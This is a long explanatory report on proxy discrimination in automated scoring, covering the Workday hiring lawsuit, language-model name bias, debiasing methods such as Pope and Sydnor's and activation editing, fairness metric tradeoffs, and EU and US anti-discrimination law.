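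Workday says it considers only qualifications, but that doesn't rebut the charge about proxies, because a qualification can be a proxy. A long series of rejections doesn't prove the charge either. If employers advance 3% of applicants, someone with no special disadvantage has about a 5% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. A rejection at 2 a.m. is good evidence of automation, but the program might only have checked for a required licence.

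For their disparate-impact claims, the plaintiffs don't have to show that the software uses a proxy. They could compare how often it recommends older and younger applicants for the same jobs, but they would need to know who applied, each applicant's age, and whether a Workday feature scored that applicant.

An expert could show that a cue matters by running the same applications through the software twice, changing only that cue. Suppose the expert changes the names on 1,000 résumés from white-sounding to Black-sounding ones, and 70 résumés lose their recommendation while 20 gain one. If the name made no difference, the gains and losses should be about equal, so a split of 70 to 20 would be strong evidence that it matters. Age is harder to test because moving a graduation date back by 20 years means either leaving a long gap or inventing 20 years of experience, and both can affect a score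 for reasons other than age.

The expert would also have to show that the cue works through the protected trait. Morehouse might change a score because of its reputation rather than its association with race. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, Morehouse is a proxy for race to the extent that it loses its usefulness once the model includes the applicant's race. A language model has no separate weight for each college, so an expert can't check this by examining a formula. Karvonen and Marks instead neutralised the model's internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated texts, and the advantage of the historically Black colleges shrank. This suggests that much of the advantage came from inferring race, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

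Outsiders rarely have that access. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no right to demand that data from them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

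Because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, the judge ordered it to produce reports it had filed with the government about its workforce. The reports may show what Workday knew about racial disparities. But the standard form counts employees by race, sex and type of job, so it doesn't cover age or the applicants the software rejected.

### Whether this is statistical discrimination at all

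A language model's response to a name is statistical discrimination of the kind Phelps described only if people with that name perform differently, on average, from other people with the same résumé, and the response reflects that difference. These experiments show that a name or college can change a decision, but they did not test either condition. The researchers assigned the names and colleges themselves, so there was no job performance to compare with the model's answers.

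Some of the results are unlikely to reflect an accurate correlation between names and job performance. Given the same jobs and the same pairs of résumés, GPT-3.5 favoured white-sounding names and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding ones. A Black-sounding name can't predict both better and worse performance in those jobs, so at least one model was wrong. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the gap grew when the prompt described the company, though the description contained nothing about the candidates. The effect of telling models to be more selective is less clear evidence, because a rational employer that raises its standard can hire two groups at different rates if its test is less reliable for one of them.

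Someone could defend the preference for Black applicants as an inference about ability. If Black applicants face more obstacles, the same résumé may represent a greater achievement and predict better work. An employer could test this by tracking how well the people it hires perform. But an equally plausible argument could support the reverse preference, so the employer would need that data before relying on either argument.

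The economists' other explanations don't fit perfectly either. One is that some employers dislike a group and will give up money to avoid hiring its members. A language model has no such dislike, but preference training could have the same effect on its decisions as a fixed bonus or penalty for belonging to a group. A stereotype learned from text is more like an employer's mistaken belief about a group's productivity, but the model may never have had a belief about productivity, because it was trained to predict words and produce responses that raters liked.

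Software trained on an employer's own records could be different. If the records are past decisions by recruiters, the software learns to predict what recruiters would decide, as the British medical school's program did with its admissions staff. If the records show how well people did the job, any use of age or race might be statistical discrimination in the economists' sense, although supervisors' ratings can be prejudiced too. The rulings in *Mobley* don't establish what Workday's features learned to predict.

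Ruth's bank could produce figures showing that Southside borrowers repaid less often. An employer whose language model prefers one name to another has no such figures unless it has checked the model's choices against how well people do the job. Without them, the employer can't defend the preference as rational, and an applicant can object to it without having to argue that even an accurate correlation can be wrong to use.

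## Training methods that limit reliance on proxies

A bank that finds its model using postcode as a stand-in for race can change how it trains the model, alter the data, or edit the model afterwards, rather than just keeping or deleting the postcode. Most of these methods make the model somewhat less accurate, and they differ in who is worse off as a result and in which objection to proxies they address.

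### Training with race in order to ignore it

In the postcode example, a borrower's true chance of default was 0.05 + 0.05P + 0.10S, where P is 1 for borrowers in the second postcode and S is 1 for members of a protected racial group. Deleting S from the model raised the weight on P from 0.05 to 0.11.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove this extra weight. The bank trains the model with S in the data, which recovers the true formula. When it scores an applicant, it replaces S with the average for all borrowers, here 0.5, whatever the applicant's race:

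0.05 + 0.05P + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.10 + 0.05P.

The postcode keeps its own effect of 0.05 and loses the 0.06 it had picked up from race.

| What the bank does | Predicted risk, first postcode | Predicted risk, second postcode | Average gap between groups | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses S | 5% or 15% | 10% or 20% | 13 points | 0 |
| Deletes S | 7% | 18% | 6.6 points | 0.0016 |
| Trains with S, then predicts with its average | 10% | 15% | 3 points | 0.0025 |
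| Deletes S and the postcode | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.0046 |

The last column shows how much the average squared error rises compared with using S. Pope and Sydnor's method is less accurate than deleting only S but more accurate than deleting both S and the postcode. They claim this greater accuracy as an advantage over banning contentious variables outright. They illustrated the method with data from a US programme that predicts which newly unemployed people will need help finding work.

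If the bank sets interest rates by predicted risk, everyone in the first postcode pays 3 points more under this method than if the bank deleted S, and everyone in the second pays 3 points less. Those who pay more include the 100 group members who live in the first postcode. If the bank instead refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%, the method changes no decisions. Predicted risk in the second postcode is still 15%, so the bank still refuses the 80% of the group who live there.

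The method addresses the objection that a bank shouldn't give a postcode a lower score because of its residents' race. It doesn't address the objection that the effect a postcode has apart from race is also a result of past discrimination.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) applied the same idea to predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date. They used records of 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial. Every input they tested was correlated with race, including the current charge and past convictions, so excluding all such inputs would have left a court with nothing to base predictions on. The distortion in each input was modest. For example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points when the model left out race and by 6.4 points when it included race. Still, they report that in their simulations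 the method led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than the kind of algorithm courts commonly use.

They also tested a second method, which trains the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone. In the postcode example, this would predict 5% and 10%. The gap between the groups would again be 3 points, but the bank would underestimate its average risk by 5 points. The method makes more difference when an input predicts risk differently in different groups. In the New York data, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the model trained on everyone with race included, but by only 1.2 points in the model trained on white defendants. Such differences can also hurt the people the method is supposed to help. If police arrest Black people on weaker grounds, an arrest is weaker evidence of risk for a Black defendant, and a model trained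 on white defendants will give it too much weight.

### The need to collect the protected trait

A bank that has never recorded its borrowers' race can't use either method, because it can't work out how much of the postcode's weight comes from race. The bank has to collect data on a trait before it can stop a model from relying on that trait. Prince and Schwarcz accept this and propose that the law require firms to collect such data and use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

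The requirement to train on protected data is hardest to accept when the data is genetic. Prince and Schwarcz point out that one purpose of banning insurers from using genetic information is to ensure that fear of insurers doesn't deter people from taking genetic tests or joining support groups for a genetic disease. Pope and Sydnor's method could ensure that joining a group never raised anyone's premium merely because it revealed a gene. But the insurer would need its customers' genetic data to train the model, and people who fear genetic discrimination have good reason not to share it.

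Lenders often guess race from surnames and addresses instead. In the postcode example, a guess based only on address would be useless for training, because it would give everyone in the second postcode an 80% chance of belonging to the group and everyone in the first a 20% chance. That is the same information as the postcode, so the model couldn't separate the effect of group membership from the effect of postcode.

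Guesses about group membership can also mislead an auditor. If the auditor counts everyone in the second postcode as a group member, the bank will seem to refuse all of the group and nobody else, when it actually refuses 80% of the group and 20% of everyone else. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traced a similar overestimate of the gap in public mortgage data to assigning each person to their most likely group. Counting each person in the second postcode as 0.8 of a group member gives the right answer here, but it would fail if the bank treated people of different races in the same postcode differently.

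### Screening and adjusting features

Lenders commonly review a model's inputs one by one and remove any that seem too closely tied to a protected trait. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a more exact version of this check. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The test looks for any range of a feature's values in which members of a protected group are heavily concentrated. It flags the feature if the group's share there is at least

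T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. A B of 3 means that the values must be at least three times as common among group members as among other people. Using B makes the test equally demanding for large and small groups. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

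Checking each range of a feature's values separately also reveals proxies that an average would hide. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members made up 91% of one small range, but the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

The postcode has a B of 4, since 80% of the group and 20% of other borrowers live in the second postcode. Sharma lets the lender choose the minimum B for flagging a proxy. A lender that chose 3 would flag the postcode, but one that chose 19, the level in Sharma's simulations, would not.

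The test can also flag the wrong features. In the earlier examples, 70% of the group and 20% of others had almost no savings, while 70% of the group and 30% of others used a certain supermarket. With B set to 3, the test flags savings, which has a ratio of 3.5, and passes the supermarket, which has a ratio of 2.3. Yet savings affected repayment directly, and the supermarket was useful only because it indicated race. An auditor who compares the model's weights with and without race, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes, would instead flag the supermarket and pass savings. Another remedy, described in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018), is for the auditor to exempt an input whose use is justified and search the rest of the model for proxies.

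Sharma also acknowledges that features can each pass the test and still reveal group membership when combined. For example, twenty-one independent clues like the supermarket would each pass, but together they would identify the right group for 97% of borrowers.

Sharma's second proposal is to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A separate model learns a correction from the borrower's other data and adds it to the feature, so that the group is not as heavily concentrated in any range of the adjusted values. A penalty on large corrections preserves as much of the original information as possible. The adjusting model needs data on group membership during training, but not when the lender scores an applicant.

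Sharma tested this on a model that uses Californian census data to predict whether people earn over $50,000. People listed as "some other race" made up 12% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's accuracy at ranking people by income from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One adjustment kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added and lowered the group's highest share to 16%.

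An adjustment may also disadvantage the group it is meant to protect. Sharma imagines a lender that caps the length of credit history it counts, because a very long history reveals old age. An older borrower with 40 good years would then score no higher on this measure than someone whose history had just reached the cap.

### Finding a proxy in one decision

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a proxy affected their own case. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic to answer this. They look for a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of the applicant. They then check whether only people of one sex could fit all of those facts.

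Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, whom a model trained on German credit data rates a good risk. The explanation for his rating includes his age, savings, previous loan, marital status and reason for borrowing, but not his sex. However, Yahya is a single man borrowing to buy a car, and the data contain no single women doing so. The explanation therefore fits only men, so Sonna and Grastien count it as proxy discrimination. They count a decision as biased if every such explanation for it either includes the protected trait or applies to only one group.

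This check doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged, and it gives people a reason they can dispute. But it depends on rules without exceptions, so if even one woman had borrowed for a car, Yahya's explanation would be acceptable. The check would find nothing in the postcode example, because both groups live in both postcodes.

### Blocking some causal paths

Causal methods begin with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. For example, race may affect where people live, which may affect their travel costs, which affect whether they can repay a loan. Someone then decides which paths from race to the prediction are acceptable.

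*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) describes a permissive version, in which race may influence the prediction except through variables that someone has named as proxies. If postcode is the proxy and R is the model's prediction, the requirement is

Pr(R | do(P = 0)) = Pr(R | do(P = 1)).

The word "do" means that someone moves the borrower to that postcode, rather than finding them there. This move must not change the prediction.

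Suppose the model adds 1 point of risk for every $100 of monthly travel costs, and living in the second postcode adds $200 to those costs. The model will add 2 points for living there even if the bank deletes the postcode. To meet the requirement, the bank has to keep the postcode in the model and subtract 2 points for people who live there. If nothing else in the data depends on postcode, deleting it is enough, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021).

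In the basic postcode example, the requirement gives everyone a predicted risk of 12.5%. Compared with deleting only S, this raises predicted risk by 5.5 points in the first postcode and lowers it by the same amount in the second. The method is therefore less accurate than Pope and Sydnor's, but it addresses a broader objection. Someone who thinks redlining explains who lives where can object to any use of the postcode, even to capture its own effect on default.

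But different diagrams can fit the same records. People with little savings may move to the second postcode because rents are low, or living there may use up their savings. The bank can use savings freely in the first case, but in the second it has to cancel the part of the savings gap that the postcode caused. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* notes that one can't in general tell from observational data whether a model meets the requirement, because that depends on the diagram. People also disagree about whether race can be a separate point in a diagram if living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what being Black means socially.

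### Equal error rates and equal precision

Other methods constrain the model's mistakes rather than how it reaches its predictions. One requirement is that innocent people should be equally likely to be flagged in every group, and guilty people equally likely to be missed. Patty and Penn call this error rate balance. Another is that predictions should be equally reliable for every group. For yes-or-no predictions, this includes equal precision. For scores, it is called calibration, meaning that a score of 70% should correspond to a 70% chance of the predicted outcome in every group.

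The two requirements conflict when groups have different base rates. Suppose a court flags defendants who it expects will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Other people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is right 75% of the time in both groups, and the court catches the same share of reoffenders. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this happens with an identity that holds for any such table:

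false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × share of reoffenders flagged,

where p is the group's base rate. If the last two terms are the same for both groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ, unless the test makes no false positives at all. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had independently proved a similar result in 2016. Both requirements can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

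The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Patty and Penn recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low risk about twice as often as Black defendants. Yet a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. The tool's critics and defenders could both be right because they were measuring different things.

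The choice between the requirements depends partly on whose concerns matter more. A judge who has to act on a label cares most about equal precision, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

Equalising the error rates also harms people. If the court raises its threshold for group A, it will release more people who go on to commit crimes. If it instead flags more innocent people in group B, it will harm them without helping anyone in group A.

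The bank's postcode rule fails both requirements. Among borrowers who would repay, it refuses 79% of the group and 19% of everyone else. Among those it refuses, 20% of the group and 10% of the others would have defaulted. The bank could equalise the first two rates by lending to about three quarters of the group members in the second postcode while still refusing everyone else there. But it would then be lending to people with a 20% risk of default and refusing people with a 10% risk because of their race.

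US law makes that kind of correction risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful disparate treatment. Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method that improved the hair-colour classifier's accuracy on blond men, avoids using the trait when the model makes a decision. However, it reduces the worst group's errors without making the groups' errors equal.

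### Editing a language model's representation of race

An employer could replace a column for race with an average. Language models have no such column, so Karvonen and Marks did something similar to the numbers inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They ran four open models on short invented scenarios in which names and other details signalled race or sex. At each layer, the difference between the average activations for Black-signalled and white-signalled text gave them a direction, u, along which the model represents race.

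When the model later reads a résumé, the edit changes each activation v to

v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 2 and 6, the edit would set every activation to 4 along that direction and leave the rest of it alone. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex.

They took the directions from the invented scenarios but tested the edit on real résumés. The tests included the company details that had produced gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points in these models, despite instructions not to discriminate. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5.

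The edit made the models slightly worse at other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A cruder edit that set the direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The drop in performance affects everyone who uses an edited model, and Black and female applicants also lose the advantage they had with the unedited models.

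The edit addresses the objection that a name or a college's racial associations shouldn't change a hiring decision, but the remaining reasons for the decision may still be poor. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, so the results may not extend to age or disability.

### When the target is wrong

All these methods assume that the model has been trained to predict the right thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an American health programme that used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant to help the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores.

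Removing proxies for race might not have fixed this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who has less access to care, costs $7,000. A model could accurately predict each patient's costs next year from their costs last year. Adding race wouldn't change the predictions, and neither would Pope and Sydnor's method. The model would also predict cost, though not illness, equally reliably for both groups.

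The fix was to change the label so that the algorithm predicted health instead of cost alone. This makes it worse at predicting spending, and some patients with high costs but less serious illnesses lose their places to sicker ones. But it addresses the simplest objection to the old scores, that they were wrong about who needed help. Courts face a similar problem because their records show arrests rather than crimes. A risk score with equal error rates across groups for arrests can still have unequal error rates for crimes.

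Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how much such faults matter compared with others. They damaged the training data of seven datasets in controlled ways and evaluated the models on undamaged data. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in the share of actual positives that the model identified.

Having too few examples from the disadvantaged group mattered less than expected. On census data used to predict high incomes, removing 80% of the women from the training set widened the gap between men and women only from 0.08 to 0.09. Removing all of them raised it to 0.21. In most of the other tests, even removing the whole group made little difference.

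This is consistent with the hair-colour classifier's failure on blond men. Its training set had many men but very few blond ones, whereas Ceccon and colleagues removed women with both high and low incomes, which doesn't create a link between sex and income for a model to learn.

False labels widened the gap much more. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners raised the gap to 0.21, as much as removing every woman from the data did. Relabelling all of them raised it to 0.55. When 20% of the labels were false, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it did in six of eight comparisons, although most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Collecting more data about a group may therefore not help if the labels are biased against it.

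The damage from false labels also depended on how strong the proxies were. In the census data, the other features predicted a person's sex very accurately, so the model could learn to apply the false labels specifically to women. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, false labels widened the gap less. In the COMPAS data, where the other features predicted race much less accurately, even relabelling every favourable case in the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap. The model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels also made it miss more favourable cases in the other group.

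## Rules on when a score may be acted on

Better training can make a score more accurate or less dependent on race, but someone still has to decide what to do with it. Lawmakers can limit that decision by requiring a higher probability, a certain kind of evidence, a human reviewer or a chance to appeal.

### A threshold that rises with the harm

The formula for Ruth's bank gives a higher threshold when a false positive does more harm. If killing someone wrongly is 99 times as bad as letting a militant go, an army should attack only when the probability that its target is a militant is above 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%.

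The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a system rates each of 1,000 men as 99.5% likely to be a militant, but only 900 of them are. The rule lets the army attack all 1,000. If letting a militant go counts as one unit of harm and attacking a man who isn't a militant counts as 99, then attacking all of them does 9,900 units of harm, 11 times the 900 units done by attacking none.

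A score may also ignore the chance that the data describe somebody else. Suppose 2% of the phones in a district have a new user the army doesn't know about, and these users are no more likely than other people there to be militants, which is also 2%. If a phone's records earn a score of 99.9%, the chance that the man carrying it is a militant is

0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.979.

Better analysis of the phone records could never raise this above 99%, but finding out who has the phone could.

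It also takes more evidence to show that a system meets a stricter threshold. The last column below shows how many randomly chosen cases someone would have to check, without finding a mistake, to be 95% confident that the system's precision meets the threshold.

| Harm of a false positive, compared with a miss | Required probability | Error-free checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times | 90% | 29 |
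| 99 times | 99% | 299 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The NSA had seven known couriers to test its program on. Lavender's list had a reported precision of 90%, so it would have failed a 99% threshold.

Even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate, a threshold doesn't resolve the objection to convicting people on statistics. If the prison yard held 1,000 men and 995 of them attacked the guard, the rule would let a court convict any of the 1,000.

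### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring individualised evidence. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling them or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means evaluating someone through automated processing of personal data, which can include data on their behaviour and movements. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough on their own.

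The ban exempts systems that help a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". It also doesn't cover predictions that aren't about individuals, such as where smugglers are likely to hide drugs.

Suppose hiding income from a benefits agency is a crime. The agency could not flag Dora, whose whole score came from her postcode and country of birth, but it could use software to help investigate Emil's undeclared wages. Mixed scores are harder to judge. Imagine an honest claimant who gets 50 points for her postcode and country of birth, and 10 more because her employer reported her wages late. She reaches the agency's threshold of 60, and the agency can argue that her score doesn't rest solely on a profile. A stricter rule would require the evidence about her conduct to be enough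 to justify flagging her without the profile.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The Act therefore doesn't stop an army from using a profile of a man's phone use to decide whether to bomb him, although it stops police from treating him as a likely criminal based only on the same profile. Only the law of war, with its presumption that he is a civilian, would limit the army's use of the profile.

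### What human reviewers add

Many rules require a person to make the final decision. The EU's data protection law generally forbids leaving decisions with serious effects entirely to a computer. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A lender would therefore not necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal.

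Reviewers tend to trust computers too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that reviewers may lack the time or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" a recommendation, and that following the computer lets them avoid responsibility. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male had little chance of finding any other mistake.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and seeing the score led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Alex Albright found a similar problem among real judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A Kentucky law had made release without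 cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff screening calls to a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even when overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information from the calls. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little except agree with it or guess. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing false scores into their work and counting how many they reject.

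### Notice, reasons and appeal

The person being scored often knows relevant facts that the reviewer doesn't know and that are missing from the model's data. If Ruth's bank refuses her credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons. If one of those reasons is a default by another woman with the same name, she can prove the mistake. In the EU, data protection law gives people the right to contest many automated decisions.

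Giving applicants the reasons for a refusal helps less when the model uses proxies. If the bank's model combines 21 equally weighted clues to race, a letter giving the four main reasons will leave out 17 of them. The letter also won't show Ruth how the bank treated other applicants, and without that she can't see that the clues together excluded Black borrowers.

An appeal also requires a living person who knows about the decision. The journalist Ahmad Zaidan learned of his SKYNET score only through a leak. Someone killed in a missile strike can't appeal, and an army can't warn a suspected militant without giving him time to escape. It could assign an officer to argue before each strike that the target is a civilian, but that officer wouldn't know how the target would explain his phone calls. Because an army can't undo a killing, it has more reason to demand individualised evidence beforehand.

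### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

These rules mostly concern individual decisions, but discrimination law can also address the pattern that many decisions produce. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a company that trains a hiring model to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, the model will give them lower scores without anyone at the company intending it, even if they are better at the job in other ways.

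US employment law has covered such cases since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even without a discriminatory motive. In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win by requiring workers to prove that a practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that in 1991 and wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The steps are much like those in housing cases, and the employer must prove that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

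In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts to the maximum degree ...". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) quotes the order and says the Justice Department then repealed its disparate-impact rules without taking public comment. The Transportation Department rescinded its rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The housing department has proposed removing its rule too, but Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out that court precedent would still allow disparate-impact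 claims in housing.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases a month after the order, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

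The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes the government's fullest argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion written for the EEOC. The office considers a disparity relevant only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. In its view, the employer needs to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and workers must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

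The company that hires for punctuality would probably win under that standard, because employers have an obvious reason to want people to arrive on time. To win, the workers would have to find another way of choosing staff that serves the company's purpose equally well. Ruth's lawyers could meet a similar requirement by pointing to the rent records, but only if they knew the bank could get those records.

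### Proxies and good intentions

The administration objects to some proxies. Hellman quotes a July 2025 Justice Department memorandum to recipients of federal funds, in which the test for a proxy is the intention behind it, as it now is in the CFPB's lending rule. The memorandum's examples include "lived experience" and geographic targeting. Under this test, a college that prefers applicants from certain neighbourhoods in order to admit more Black students is using a proxy, but a bank whose model picks out the same neighbourhoods unintentionally is not.

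This also affects how firms can correct a model. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that view, the company should be legally safe if it stopped selecting for punctuality because punctuality was a poor measure of good work, but it might not be if it made the same change to hire more people from a particular ethnic group. A bank that uses Pope and Sydnor's method could say it aims to stop race from influencing the weight on postcode, whatever the effect on the racial balance, but courts might not accept the distinction.

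### Arguments about liability without intent

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that liability for disparities pushes employers to discriminate by race. Almost every job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so a cautious employer may adjust its hiring until the disparity disappears. New Haven did something like this in *Ricci* when it discarded its firefighters' exam results. The office argues that if the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate, the government can't pressure private employers to do it either.

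In Coate and Loury's model, an employer that has to equalise hiring rates may find it cheapest to hire people who clearly failed the test. But Title VII doesn't require equal rates, and an employer can defend an unequal one by showing that its test measures something the job requires. New Haven lost in Ricci v. DeStefano because it threw out the results of a promotion test without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. The pressure to use quotas therefore depends on how difficult and expensive it is to validate a test. A small employer that buys its screening software may be unable to validate it without the vendor's data.

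Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as a check on whether a screening tool works. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), she argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A rule that requires intent would rarely apply to such a system, because the model has no intentions and the employer may not know what the model is doing. Liability for effects gives the employer a reason to find out how the model screens people.

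That argument is strong against tools that predict job performance badly, but not against accurate proxies that an employer can't replace. Someone who thinks such proxies can also wrong people needs a different rule, such as the ban on scoring borrowers by race. If accuracy is all that matters, there is reason to support the stricter version of disparate impact, because the Office of Legal Counsel's version would protect a convenient tool that barely predicts anything.

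For now, workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that neither Congress nor the courts have changed the law. Workday therefore still faces such claims over its hiring software. New York and New Jersey expanded their rules in December 2025, and states including California, Colorado and Massachusetts also allow these claims. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing group, reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections. An employer that follows the federal view may therefore still lose in court.

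### Indirect discrimination in Europe

In EU law, the equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, even unintentionally, is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The company that hires for punctuality would have to explain why it couldn't, for example, judge applicants by the quality of their work.

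The Court of Justice applied these rules to a geographic proxy in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The Court said she could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. The same reasoning might help a white borrower whom a bank refuses because most people in her postcode are Black.

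Indirect discrimination law still depends on a link to a protected trait. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system may sort people into new categories that don't correlate with any such trait, and that this can be unfair without violating most discrimination statutes.

The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias and design systems so that a human supervisor can override them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

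### Giving sellers nothing to infer from

People could withhold information from firms instead of restricting what firms do with it. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using AI agents to shop anonymously. The agent would buy through an account it controls, pay with a single-use card and have the goods sent to a parcel locker. A shop that doesn't know who the customer is can't set a price based on their race, home address or past purchases.

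Deleting race from a lending model leaves the model with other clues to race, whereas a shopping agent that reveals nothing about its customer removes them all. But Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that device details, payment details or a delivery address could still give the shop clues about the customer. For example, delivery to a locker in Southside would give the shop much the same information as a Southside zip code.

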